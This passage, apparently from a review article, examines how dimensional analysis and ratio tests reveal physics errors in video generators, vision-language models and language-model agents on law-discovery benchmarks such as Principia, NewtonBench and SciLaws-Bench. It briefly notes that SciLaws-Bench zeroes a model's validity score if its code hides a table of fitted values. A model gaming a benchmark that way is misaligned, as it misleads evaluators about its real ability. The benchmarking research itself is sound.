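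The method cannot correct an error by a constant factor. A model that answers 84 centimetres per second when the true speed is 42, and 840 when it is 420, has a slope of 1 but an accuracy of zero. A slope near 1 after EquiSD is also weaker evidence about what the model learned from video, because the training rewarded this property. A developer could even guarantee a slope of 1, as with networks that work in dimensionless variables, by asking for the speed in ball diameters per second and multiplying by the diameter.

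### Unit errors in written physics

Language models seem to make few unit errors in written physics problems. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 520 questions, mostly at graduate level, about the physics of solids and liquids. GPT-4o sorted the mistakes of 17 of the models by type and found between zero and six unit or dimensional errors per model. For OpenAI's o3, it counted 4 such errors, 147 conceptual errors and 116 mathematical or logical ones.

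These counts may be too low. An algebra mistake that loses a factor of length also makes the units wrong, but GPT-4o may have counted it only as a mathematical error. And when the answer is a formula in symbols given in the question, there are no units to convert.

Many wrong answers also have the right units. One question asks for the average lifetime of a particle that decays into two lighter ones. The correct formula contains the factor 8π, but o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave 32π. Their formulas have the dimension of time and depend correctly on every mass, but give a lifetime four times too long. A dimensional check can't detect this mistake, just as it can't detect a constant error in a video model.

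Newer models make far fewer mistakes of any kind. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on calculations that hospital physicists perform, such as setting the radiation dose for a treatment. A program converted the units before comparing each answer with the reference. The four best models scored between 99.3 and 100 percent. Only five of their answers marked wrong contained a real mistake, and three of those mistakes were misplaced decimal points.

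Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was not among the top four, left out a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient in 19 of 20 calculations of one type. Checking the units would not catch this error, because the correction is the square of a ratio of two distances and is therefore dimensionless. In one example, leaving it out changed the result by 3 percent.

A broader review, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found that faulty questions and grading had made models look much worse than they were. Experts examined 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks and attributed only 19 to the model. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 79 and 95 percent. The recurring mistakes the review describes are answering a related question, overlooking special cases and applying a result where it doesn't hold, none of which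 is a unit error. The review did not cover CMPhysBench, where the best accuracy is about 29 percent, so the low scores there may also partly reflect faulty questions or grading.

A model can make few unit errors without checking units. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), a study of how models react to mistakes planted in their reasoning, reports that models often checked or backtracked after mathematical errors but often failed to notice unit errors. GPT-4o mini, for example, accepted a wrong conversion and used it in the rest of its calculation.

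A written problem usually supplies every number, while a video question requires the model to measure something first, which makes it more likely to use a remembered value instead. Similar errors can still occur in text. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an average score of 98.7 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but also finds that strong models sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question requires. On the QuantiPhy project page, GPT-5.1 likewise often answers questions about falling objects with a value close to Earth's gravity, even when the video implies a different acceleration.

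## Ratio tests of gravity and other laws in generated video

A video generator turns a text prompt, often with a starting image, into a series of frames. The frames have no reliable length scale or clock, so if a ball seems to fall too slowly, the cause could be wrong gravity, slow motion or a scene that is larger than it looks.

Early tests did not separate these possibilities. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models from scratch on two-dimensional simulations. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physical laws those models learned generalised poorly outside the training conditions. Other researchers compared generated clips with films of real experiments, but a clip can differ from the film and still obey the law. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an audit of one such benchmark, in which revising the prompts, films and scoring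 weights changed the generators' ranking.

### Two balls and one dimensionless group

Suppose the time t that a ball takes to fall from rest depends only on the height h, gravity g and the ball's mass m. By the Buckingham Pi theorem, these four quantities form one dimensionless group. Mass drops out, as it did for the pendulum, so the group is gt²/h, and it must have the same value for every fall. For two balls in the same scene,

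gt₁²/h₁ = gt₂²/h₂, and therefore t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂.

Gravity and the unknown scales cancel in the ratio of two fall times. At 24 frames per second, drops of 1 and 4 metres last 10.8 and 21.7 frames on Earth. They last 21.7 and 43.3 frames if the video runs at half speed, and 26.8 and 53.7 frames on the Moon. In each case the 4-metre drop takes twice as long, so the squared ratio of the times is 4, which is also the ratio of the heights.

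Air resistance adds the air's density ρ and the ball's diameter d to the list. Six quantities form three groups, and the theorem now gives only

gt²/h = F(h/d, ρd³/m).

Two identical balls at different heights have different values of h/d, so the squared ratio no longer has to be 4. With the usual drag formula and a drag coefficient of 0.5, it is 4.07 for tennis balls and about 4.6 for table-tennis balls. If both balls fell at their terminal speed almost all the way, it would approach 16. A tester who ignored air resistance could therefore reject a correct video of a light ball. For their two-ball test, Thozhiyoor and colleagues used ordinary sports balls, drops of at most 4 metres and a prompt that ruled out air resistance.

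### How different errors affect the measurements

They took three measurements. The effective gravity is 2h/t², where h is the height in the scene they rendered to make the starting image. The timing ratio is the one derived above. The lag is the number of extra frames the upper ball needs to cover the distance that the lower ball fell. Identical balls that start together should cover equal distances in equal times, so the lag should be zero, even in air.

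The table shows what several kinds of error would do to drops of 1 and 4 metres, if the tester counts time from the first frame:

| What the video shows | Effective gravity, lower and upper ball | Squared timing ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fall | 9.8 and 9.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct fall at half speed | 2.5 and 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Both balls hover for 10 frames, then fall correctly | 2.7 and 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
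| Both balls fall at the same constant speed | upper value is a quarter of the lower | 16 | 0 |
| Upper ball has half the gravity | 9.8 and 4.9 | 8 | 4.5 frames |

A uniformly slow clip changes only the effective gravity. The lag stays at zero even if the clip changes speed partway through, because the change affects both balls equally at every moment. But a zero lag does not show that the balls accelerate, so the timing ratio is also needed. A lag can also occur because one ball starts late.

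### Effective gravity in six generators

Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested Veo 3, Hunyuan, and two sizes each of Wan and Cosmos. Each generator received a rendered first frame and a text prompt. There were 75 scenes with one ball, which each generator continued four times, and 50 scenes with two. The table gives effective gravity in metres per second squared for the single balls, before and after a correction for slow clips:

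| Generator | Mean | Median | Mean after correction | Range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 9.39 | 1.3–29 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 13.78 | 1.8–321 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 | 13.85 | 1.6–105 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | 10.34 | 1.4–70 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | 10.24 | 1.8–49 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 10.86 | 1.8–76 |

The paper gives the overall range as 0.38 to 2.27, but the 0.38 comes from a variant that received the ball's path as an extra input. The ordinary generators averaged between 1.51 and 2.27.

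For the correction, they used 30 scenes to estimate the average factor by which falls lasted too long, then divided the fall times in the other 45 scenes by that factor, which was 2.43 for Wan 5B. This brought the average effective gravities closer to 9.81 m/s² but left a wide spread, because the correction multiplies every effective gravity from one generator by the same number and so cannot change their relative spread.

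The failure rules out one fixed clock per generator, but each scene could still have its own clock. Thozhiyoor and colleagues partly tested this by using two runs of a scene to correct the other two. For Veo 3, the middle half of the corrected results lay between 8.6 and 11.1, so much of its error was the same each time it continued the same image. The cause could be a different clock for each scene or a wrong dependence on height, since each scene had its own height. Results for the other generators still varied widely, mostly because repeated runs of the same scene disagreed.

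The two-ball scenes remove this ambiguity. The upper ball lagged by an average of 6.7 frames for Veo 3, 4.0 for Cosmos 14B and 2.2 for Wan 14B. In the smaller models it was ahead, by an average of 2.8 frames for Cosmos 2B and 4.2 for Wan 5B. Some individual errors were much larger, in both directions. For Veo 3, lags ranged from −42 to 28 frames in clips of about two seconds.

Giving a scale in the prompt did not help. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tried prompts that stated the ball's diameter and height, the camera's position and the value of gravity. The mean effective gravity rose slightly for Wan 5B, to 2.06, and fell to 1.63 for Veo 3 and 1.25 for Cosmos 2B.

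They suggest that slow-motion footage in the training data may be one cause of the slow falls. That would explain a low effective gravity, but not why two balls in the same clip fall differently.

### Training generators to fall correctly

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for Wan 5B on 100 rendered clips of single falling balls, keeping the model's original weights fixed. Training took about six hours on two processors. The adapter raised the mean effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², about 65 percent of Earth's. Retraining the whole model on the same clips and adding a stage of reward training reached only 4.07 m/s².

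This rise alone doesn't show that the model learned anything about gravity. All the training clips ran at normal speed, so the adapter may have taught it mainly to stop producing slow motion. The two-ball results are better evidence, because a change of clock cannot affect the lag. Although the training clips contained only one ball, the average lag shrank from −4.2 to −0.95 frames, and lags that had ranged from −35 to 30 frames now ranged from −8 to 4.

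Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained a generator with an explicit physical penalty instead. If v is an object's apparent velocity in pixels per frame, constant acceleration means that v changes by the same amount at every step. The penalty is therefore

|v(next) − 2v(now) + v(previous)|².

The penalty made the acceleration steadier in falls, throws and slides. But it has units, so it depends on the size of the motion as well as its shape. Halving every velocity cuts the penalty to a quarter, and an object that disappears incurs none. Le and colleagues observed objects vanishing, and added a second penalty that keeps their appearance close to that in a simulated video. Dividing the first penalty by the square of the typical speed would make it dimensionless and remove the advantage of slower motion. Neither version would favour Earth's gravity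 over the Moon's, since any constant acceleration satisfies both.

### Principia: eight kinds of motion

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, extended the two-object test to eight phenomena. They filmed 401 scenes with carefully matched objects, then used image-editing models to change backgrounds and lighting, for a total of 529 scenes. Each generator continued the first frame of a scene. For each object, the benchmark computes a quantity F that should be the same for both, such as h/t² for falling balls. The score is

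S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

The score equals 1 if the two values agree, 0.67 if one is twice the other and 0.5 if one is three times the other. For projectiles and collisions, the score is only the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther.

Wan 2.2 14B had the best average, 0.419. Google's Omni scored 0.409, Veo 3.1 scored 0.379, and the other three generators scored between 0.15 and 0.21. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a benchmark of visual quality.

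Dimensional analysis alone predicts only some of the relations in the benchmark:

| Phenomenon | Expected relation | Does it follow from dimensional analysis? | Best generator | Real films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall | h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)² | yes | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Rebound to height r | r₁/h₁ = r₂/h₂ | yes, if the ball's size and stiffness don't matter | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Blocks of different mass sliding down equal ramps | t₁ = t₂ | yes, if friction is the same | 0.85 | 0.96 |
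| Pendulums of length ℓ and period T | T₁/T₂ = √(ℓ₁/ℓ₂) | yes, for equal angles | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Stretch x of equal springs | x₁/x₂ = m₁/m₂ | yes, if one stiffness constant describes the spring | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Solid and hollow cylinders rolling down ramps | hollow one arrives later, by a known factor | no | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Balls launched after rolling from different heights | ball from the higher start lands farther | no | 0.25 | 1.00 |
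| Balls hitting blocks | higher start or lighter block gives a longer push | only for height | 0.07 | 1.00 |

For the sliding blocks, mass drops out for the same reason as in free fall. The time must be √(s/g) multiplied by some function of the ramp's angle and the friction coefficient, where s is the length of the slide. For the cylinders, dimensional analysis shows only that the time depends on I/(mR²), where I is the moment of inertia, m the mass and R the radius. The equation of motion shows that the time is proportional to √(1 + I/(mR²)), so a thin hollow cylinder takes about 15 percent longer than a solid one.

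The spring test shows how easily an extra quantity can affect a ratio test. The prompt asks for blocks that start with the springs compressed, and the benchmark measures the lowest point of the first swing. If a spring of stiffness k starts compressed by a length c, its greatest stretch is 2mg/k + c, which is not proportional to mass, unlike the stretch at rest, mg/k. This may be one reason even the real films score lowest on springs.

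The high scores for sliding and rolling also call for cautious interpretation, because a generator that always moved both objects identically would score 1 for the sliding blocks and about 0.93 for the cylinders, but only 0.4 for balls falling from heights of 1 and 4 metres. Omni's scores fit this pattern, with 0.85 for sliding, 0.78 for rolling and 0.30 for free fall.

### Detecting violations instead of producing them

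Thozhiyoor and colleagues also showed videos to four vision-language models and asked whether the physics was correct. Some videos were real or correctly simulated, while others were simulated to violate the relation, for example by giving the longer pendulum the shorter period. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right in about 67 percent of cases, and the other three in 50 to 55 percent. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 90 percent of cases on springs but in less than half on rolling cylinders.

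Newer models are much better at some related judgments. When Cui and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol about directions, trends and the order of events, its score for a video matched the reference exactly in 95.3 percent of cases. Those questions didn't require checking a numerical ratio, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Failed scenes and measurement errors

A video can score low on Principia without showing a wrong ratio, because it scores zero if an object moves in the wrong direction or barely moves as expected. The appendix specifies this zero, although the main text describes filtering such videos out. Cosmos 2.5 2B averaged 0.08 on sliding blocks. Wrong ratios alone would produce that score only if one value of F were about 25 times the other. More likely, many blocks never slid properly, as in one published example where both stayed still. The averages therefore combine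 failures to carry out the experiment with violations of the law. Excluding the failures, however, could make a generator look good based on the few videos that worked.

Tracking errors are too small to explain most of the gap. The same software gave real films scores between 0.88 and 1. Simulated camera movement hardly changed these scores except for projectiles, where a sideways pan of 10 percent lowered the score from 1 to 0.42. Generated objects may be harder to track because they sometimes change shape or duplicate. Timing also limits precision in short falls. A correct fall of 1 metre lasts about 11 frames, so an error of one frame changes the squared time by nearly a fifth.

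Movement towards or away from the camera can distort even a dimensionless ratio, because the same displacement looks smaller from farther away. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a ball has fallen four times as far at the second measurement as at the first, but its distance from the camera has grown from 1.10 to 1.20 units. The measured ratio is 4 × 1.10/1.20, or about 3.67. They estimate the change in distance from the camera and correct for it, which reduced the average error in the distance ratio from 12.5 to 4.6 percent on motion-capture recordings. The correction works only for balls that move in a straight line in front of a fixed camera, and it cannot compare the distances of two different balls.

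### Newer generators

Cui and colleagues tested eight generators in November 2026, including Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3. A measured ratio scores 1 if it is correct and 0.5 if it is half or double the correct value. Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3 averaged 0.76 for relations within one object's motion and 0.67 for relations between two objects. The gap was wider for oscillation and balance, where both scored about 0.95 within one object but 0.72 and 0.63 between objects. For example, a generated pendulum can swing with a steady period that is wrong for its length.

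In most of the errors, the two objects behaved too much alike. Cui and colleagues divide the logarithm of the observed ratio by the logarithm of the predicted one, ignoring signs. The result is 1 if the difference between the objects is the right size and 0 if they behave identically, much like the response slope for vision-language models. The median was 0.33 for Seedance 2.5 and 0.17 for MiniMax-H3. For two pendulums whose periods should differ by a factor of 2, these medians correspond to factors of only 1.26 and 1.12.

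*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 tasks that need no absolute scale, in mechanics, optics, fluids and other fields. In one, a single ball falls freely. Since distance grows as the square of time, the distances it covers in three equal intervals should have the ratio 1:3:5. Of the eight generators tested, Seedance 2.5 had the best overall score, 57.8 out of 100. The eight averaged only 26.6 on free fall, and at least 12 of those points came from a separate score for keeping the objects visible and consistent. Simulated videos with correct physics scored about 97 on tasks of similar difficulty, so the measurements work at least on clean animations.

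These benchmarks differ greatly in how severely they treat the same error. If a ratio is 50 percent too large, the scores are:

| Benchmark | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Principia | 0.80 |
| PhysQ2QBench | 0.67 |
| World Models' Last Exam, distances in free fall | 0.17 |

The rise from 0.42 on Principia to 0.67 on PhysQ2QBench therefore does not measure progress. But within each newer benchmark, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3 clearly beat older generators such as Wan 2.2.

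Visual quality also remains a poor guide to physical accuracy. In *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Seedance 2.5 scored 92 out of 100 for following text prompts but 30 for mechanics and conservation laws, which was still the highest mechanics score of any model tested.

### When both objects share the same error

Ratio tests cannot detect a wrong value of gravity that applies to the whole scene. To look for this error, Wang and colleagues gave video generators the first frame of a laboratory experiment and used an object of known size to convert pixels to metres. Some generated motions fitted the right kind of equation with the wrong constants. Genie 3's pendulum fitted a damped oscillation almost perfectly, but its period was 1.90 seconds instead of 1.06. Seedance 2.0 produced the highest acceleration for a falling ball, at only 1.84 metres per second squared.

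This approach again leaves the clip's clock unknown, but comparing different experiments can help. If a clip runs too slowly by a factor k, a pendulum's period is multiplied by k and a falling ball's apparent acceleration is divided by k². For Seedance 2.0, the pendulum implies a factor of 3.0 and the falling ball 2.3, so slow motion could account for much of both errors. For Wan 2.7, the factors are 1.7 and 7.8, which no single clock can explain, although the generator could have used a different speed in each clip. Putting a pendulum and a falling ball in the same video would settle this, because gT²/ℓ and gt²/h both have known values and the two objects would share the same clock, length scale and value of g.

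## What law-discovery benchmarks measure, and where units enter

A tester must already know the law to run a ratio test on a video. Law-discovery benchmarks test whether a program or a language model can find the law from a table of data or from experiments in a simulator. Some use real laws, which a language model may have memorized. Others use altered laws, so their designers have to decide how to handle the units.

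### The Feynman equations and SRBench

The Feynman equations became a standard test set after the AI Feynman paper published them. SRBench, which William La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, compares symbolic regression programs on these equations and other datasets under common rules. It counts an equation as recovered even if it differs from the true one by a constant factor or an added constant. Tenachi and colleagues used the same rule for PhySO.

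This rule can accept formulas with inconsistent units. If the true law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², then Gm₁m₂/r² + 5 also counts as a recovery, although it adds a pure number to a force. Under the same rule, a program could recover 22 percent of the Feynman equations without any data, because units determine those equations up to a constant factor.

The Feynman data also treat constants of nature as inputs. In the data for gravity, G varies from row to row, as the masses do. No experimenter could collect such data, and they make the task easier. A program can detect directly that the force is proportional to G, and it can use G's units. If the distance is also an input, dimensional analysis then requires an inverse-square law, without any measurements (see the section on orbits). In real measurements, G would be a fixed number inside a coefficient, like g for the network trained on falls on Earth.

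### Formulas that language models already know

A language model may recall a textbook formula without being given any data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured how often this happens. They gave ten OpenAI models the name, units and typical range of each variable, but no data, and asked each model five times for the formula. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the five answers had the right structure, whatever their coefficients. The models recalled 58.8 percent of the Feynman equations on average, and GPT-6 recalled 76 percent.

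The prompt stated the units, so a model may have derived some of these answers by dimensional analysis instead of recalling them. But units alone determine too few of the equations to explain most of the result. Either way, a language model can score well on the Feynman equations without learning anything from the data.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, responded with 239 problems designed to make recall harder. Of these, 111 are known equations in an unfamiliar form and 128 are synthetic. An equation in an unfamiliar form might be Newton's law solved for distance:

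r = √(Gm₁m₂/F).

Few textbooks print the rearranged equation, but a model that remembers the original can rearrange it, as *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) points out. Rearranging also leaves the dimensionless groups unchanged, so units narrow the search as much as before.

Models cannot recall a synthetic equation, but its units may make no physical sense. For example, the law of the simulated oscillator that InsightSR nearly recovered contains both sin x and x³, where x is a position. The law is dimensionally consistent only if several of its numbers are really constants with units, including a length inside the sine, so a strict unit rule would reject the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues also object that synthetic equations don't correspond to anything in nature.

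### Altered laws with consistent units

Zheng and colleagues instead altered real laws, changing exponents or operations in 12 laws of physics to get 108 new ones. Each new law appears in three settings, once alone and twice inside a larger system, for a total of 324 tasks. A language-model agent (a language model that can take actions, such as running experiments) chooses the inputs, receives the simulator's output and then submits a formula. It has ten rounds, with up to 20 experiments in each.

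In one of the easier tasks, gravity falls with distance to the power 1.5:

F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5.

If G′ had the same units as G, the right side would not have units of force. Zheng and colleagues therefore give G′ the dimension L^2.5M⁻¹T⁻² instead of G's L³M⁻¹T⁻². They keep all their altered laws dimensionally consistent in this way.

Their altered versions of Hooke's law for springs go further. In one of them, the force is

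F = 2k₁x² + k₂x + k₃x^(−0.5),

where x is the stretch and each constant has different units. If every term may have its own constant, a dimensional check excludes almost nothing, as an earlier section showed with two formulas for gravity.

Consistent units also don't make a law physically plausible. Zheng and colleagues classify about a third of their altered laws as violating some other physical principle. For example, F = G′m₁/r² depends on only one of the masses, so two unequal bodies would pull on each other with unequal forces. In several altered laws of heat transfer, the heat grows without limit as the temperature difference approaches zero.

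### What the constant's units would give away

If an agent knows the units of force, mass and distance, but not those of G′, the formula F = G′m₁m₂/rⁿ passes the dimensional check for any exponent n, whether 1.5 or 2, provided that G′ has dimension L^(1+n)M⁻¹T⁻².

Now suppose the agent also knows that G′ has dimension L^2.5M⁻¹T⁻². If the force is G′ᵃ m₁ᵇ m₂ᶜ rᵈ, each base dimension gives one equation:

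- time: −2a = −2, so a = 1
- length: 2.5a + d = 1, so d = −1.5
- mass: −a + b + c = 1, so b + c = 2

The agent has found the altered exponent without running an experiment. It still doesn't know how the force depends on the ratio of the masses, because dimensional analysis gives only

F = (G′m₁m₂/r^1.5) f(m₁/m₂).

One of the harder tasks has the law F = G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5, whose constant has the same dimension as the constant in the easier law. The agent would have to vary the masses to distinguish the two laws.

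In optics, units would help much less. Snell's law relates the angles at which light enters and leaves a boundary to the refractive indices of the two materials. These quantities are all dimensionless, so every altered version of the law has the same units.

The general instructions in NewtonBench do not mention units. In the published example for gravity, the agent enters numbers for two masses and a distance and receives a number for the force, all without units. Partial information about units could mislead an agent. If the agent recognised the quantities and assumed the usual units for G, dimensional analysis would lead it to the inverse-square law, which is wrong in this example.

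### Measuring the exponent

An agent can find the exponent without units by changing the distance and comparing the forces. In the published example, both masses were 2, and GPT-4.1 received these results:

| Distance | Force |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ |

Doubling the distance made the force 2.83 (2^1.5) times smaller, whereas under an inverse-square law it would have become four times smaller. GPT-4.1 still submitted the inverse-square law, which passes a dimensional check when G has its usual units. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model's inability to calculate precisely. It found the correct law when they gave it a code interpreter.

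GPT-5 was the best of the 11 models, solving 75.9 percent of all tasks without a code interpreter and 40.3 percent of those that combined the hardest laws with the most complex systems. GPT-4.1 solved 5.8 percent without code and 18.9 percent with it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Original and altered laws in SciGame

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each real law with an altered, dimensionally consistent version and directly compares success on the two. Twenty pairs come from the history of science and 24 from papers published between April and September 2026, a period chosen to make memorisation unlikely. The task descriptions state the units of the inputs and outputs, which are the same for both laws in a pair, so the units don't show which law applies.

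In one version of the test, the agent receives four measurements and no candidate formulas. It succeeds if its formula is exactly right and its predictions are accurate for new inputs. Averaged over nine models, the success rates were:

| Source of the law | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| History of science | 58.6% | 0% |
| Recent papers | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws keep the models from adopting new ones. The small number of measurements could also explain part of the gap, because four may be enough to confirm a familiar law but too few to find an unfamiliar one. However, from four measurements the models found some altered versions of recent laws but none of the altered historical laws. Unless the historical alterations were harder to find, this difference supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

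Letting the agents choose their own experiments, with no fixed limit, did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on altered recent laws rose from 9.7 to 16.7 percent, but it found only 1.7 percent of the altered historical laws. In this version, an agent stops when its confidence in one hypothesis passes a threshold, so overconfidence in a familiar law could end the search early.

Zhao and colleagues also score the agents' written explanations on three criteria. An agent can meet one of them by correctly stating how the output scales, for example that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. It can also meet this criterion by correctly comparing two experiments, without mentioning scaling or units.

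### Fit and scientific validity in SciLaws-Bench

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, from 118 problems in current research and tested 14 models on it. In one part, a model receives real data and submits a formula, which gets separate scores for fit and validity. The fit score is 0.5 if the formula predicts new data as well as the best published one, and 1 if its predictions are perfect. The validity score is the share of scientific requirements that the formula meets, or zero if the model's code contains a hidden table of fitted values. GPT-6 had the highest average scores, 0.51 for fit and 0.83 for validity.

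Huang and colleagues found that the fit and validity scores were only weakly related. They compared pairs of formulas that different models had submitted for the same problem. The formula with the better fit also had the higher validity score in 53.6 percent of 9,279 comparisons, counting a tie in validity as half an agreement. Unrelated scores would agree 50 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 66.4 percent among pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4.

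Ties pull this figure towards 50 percent, and they are probably common because a typical problem has only about seven requirements. If half of the comparisons were ties, for example, agreement in the other half would be 57.2 percent, which is still a weak relationship.

In a problem about how gold nuclei capture neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max submitted the formula with the best fit, but the formula had a second peak that is not in the data and met only two of five requirements. In another problem, about the proton's electric charge distribution, seven models met every requirement but had a fit score of zero.

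Huang and colleagues list the kinds of requirement they use. A formula may have to rise or fall with a given input, stay finite, positive or within bounds, approach the right limit, or contain a particular variable or term. The list includes neither dimensional consistency nor a scaling test, although a requirement about a limit could partly test scaling.

The format of the answers would also make a dimensional check difficult. The models write fitted constants as plain numbers in code, without units. For the proton, GPT-5.4-mini submitted

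(r + (1 − r)e^(−ax)) / (1 + bx + cx²),

where x is the square of the momentum transferred to the proton. The constants a and b must have the units of 1/x, and c those of 1/x². The formula met every validity requirement, but a strict unit check would reject it. A lenient check would accept it along with almost any other formula.

A more useful score might count the dimensional constants that a formula needs. The proton formula needs three. For the amount of carbon dioxide that a material absorbs at pressure P, GPT-5.5 submitted a known formula:

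n = n_s bP / (1 + (bP)ᵗ)^(1/t).

This formula needs only two dimensional constants, n_s, which is the largest amount the material can hold, and b, which makes bP dimensionless. Counting dimensional constants would favour formulas with few hidden scales, as Bridgman recommended, but it could also penalise a correct law that needs several.

### Memory and the new part of a law

In the other part of SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues added new terms to a published law and let the model experiment on a simulator. They also tested which published formulas the models could recall without data. All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 problems, and no model recalled it for another 46.

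On the 11 familiar problems, the models recovered the published part of the law in 92 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent on the 46 unfamiliar ones. They recovered the whole law, including the new terms, in only about 12 to 13 percent of cases in both groups. Memory therefore helped with the published part but not with the new terms. GPT-6 recovered the whole law in 42 percent of all cases, well above the average.

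### Unfamiliar forces and unfamiliar units

The laws in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) can differ from familiar physics in more than an exponent. Its 22 simulated worlds include forces that fade exponentially, hidden particles and extra dimensions. The agent places particles, observes their motion, and submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, it needs accurate predictions and an explanation score of at least 90 percent. The best of 11 models passed only about half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed when they had to uncover something hidden, such as a new kind of particle.

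The general prompt names no units, but an agent can still discover a hidden dimensional constant by changing the scale of its experiments. If a force is proportional to 1/rⁿ, doubling the distance always reduces it by the same factor. If it is proportional to e^(−r/ℓ)/r², the factor depends on the starting distance. With ℓ = 2, the force falls by a factor of 6.6 between r = 1 and r = 2, and by a factor of 10.9 between r = 2 and r = 4. This difference shows that the law contains a constant with the dimension of length.

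*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces familiar units with invented ones. In its simulated room, LongChang, distance is measured in bricks and time in counts, so an agent cannot directly compare a measured acceleration with the 9.81 metres per second squared it remembers. It can still notice that heavy objects in the room fall more slowly than light ones, because that comparison needs no conversion.

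The agents could explore freely and did not know to look for a law. In the 14 scenes with altered physics, GPT-6 Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 percent of runs, while 11 other models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, the rate rose to 28.6 percent. A correct report also had to state any constants the agent could determine in bricks and counts.

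### How the scores treat units

None of these five benchmarks includes dimensional consistency among its main scores:

| Benchmark | Units the agent sees | Main scores | Closest thing to a dimensional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | none in the general instructions | structure of the formula; prediction error | none, although the true laws are consistent |
| SciGame | units of inputs and outputs | predictions and exact formula; explanation | an explanation can earn credit for correct scaling |
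| SciLaws-Bench | often in the names of the data columns | fit and validity, or structure of the formula | some requirements concern limits |
| DiscoverPhysics | none in the general prompt | predictions and explanation | none |
| LongChang | bricks and counts | correct law with experimental support | constants must be right in these units |

NewtonBench can accept a dimensionally inconsistent formula. A language model judges whether the submitted formula has the same structure as the true one, ignoring the values of constants. One example in the judge's instructions treats Cx₁x₂/x₃² and x₁x₂/x₃² as equivalent. If these formulas describe gravity, the second lacks the constant needed to convert units of mass squared over distance squared into units of force.

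The prediction error in NewtonBench also depends on the units. For each prediction, Zheng and colleagues calculate

log(predicted value + 1) − log(true value + 1),

which adds a pure number to a physical quantity. Suppose the true force is 0.01 newtons and the model predicts 0.02. The difference is then about 0.01. In micronewtons, the values are 10,000 and 20,000, and the difference is 0.69, about 70 times as large for the same mistake. Wiemann and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the squared error in the trajectories by their variance, which cancels the units.

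### Whether units help language-model agents

The clearest evidence that units help comes from search programs that do not use language models, such as PhySO and Bruneton's QDSR. A language model might gain less from being given units, since it may already know the formula or infer the units from the variable names. As noted earlier, the tests of InsightSR do not establish whether this is so.

*Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. It describes dimensional analysis as one way experts narrow a search, and introduces an agent, KeplerAgent, that looks for similar structure before it searches for an equation. One of the agent's tools looks for symmetries in differential equations, including scaling. If a population N grows at the rate aN, doubling N doubles that rate. If it grows at the rate aN(1 − N/K), where K is the largest population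 the environment can support, doubling N alone does not double the rate. The tool can therefore detect the effect of a fixed scale such as K. A change of units would not reveal this effect, because the numerical value of K would change along with that of N.

KeplerAgent recovered more equations than PySR alone or other methods based on language models. But it also had tools for symmetries other than scaling, for plotting data and for running code, so this result does not show how much scaling contributed. None of its tools specifically checks units.

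The main comparisons in the five benchmarks vary the law, the experiments or the available tools, but not the information about units. A direct test could give agents the same altered laws in three versions: without units, with units for the inputs and output, and with units for the constants as well. For gravity with an exponent of 1.5, units for the inputs and output alone should not help and might lead the agent to guess the inverse-square law. If the agent also had the constant's units, it could work out the exponent immediately, so a higher score would show skill in dimensional analysis but not in learning from experiments. The test would be more informative if the agent had to distinguish G′m₁m₂/r^1.5 from G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5, because units would then narrow the search without determining the law.

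## Whether a dimensional check can show that a model's ontology matches the world

Suppose a model passed a dimensional check that its designers had not built in. It would be tempting to conclude that the model represents the world in terms of real masses, lengths and forces. This is a claim about the model's ontology, the set of variables and kinds of thing in terms of which it represents its environment. The argument runs as follows:

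- Relations between real physical quantities hold in any units.
- The relations between this model's variables also hold in any units.
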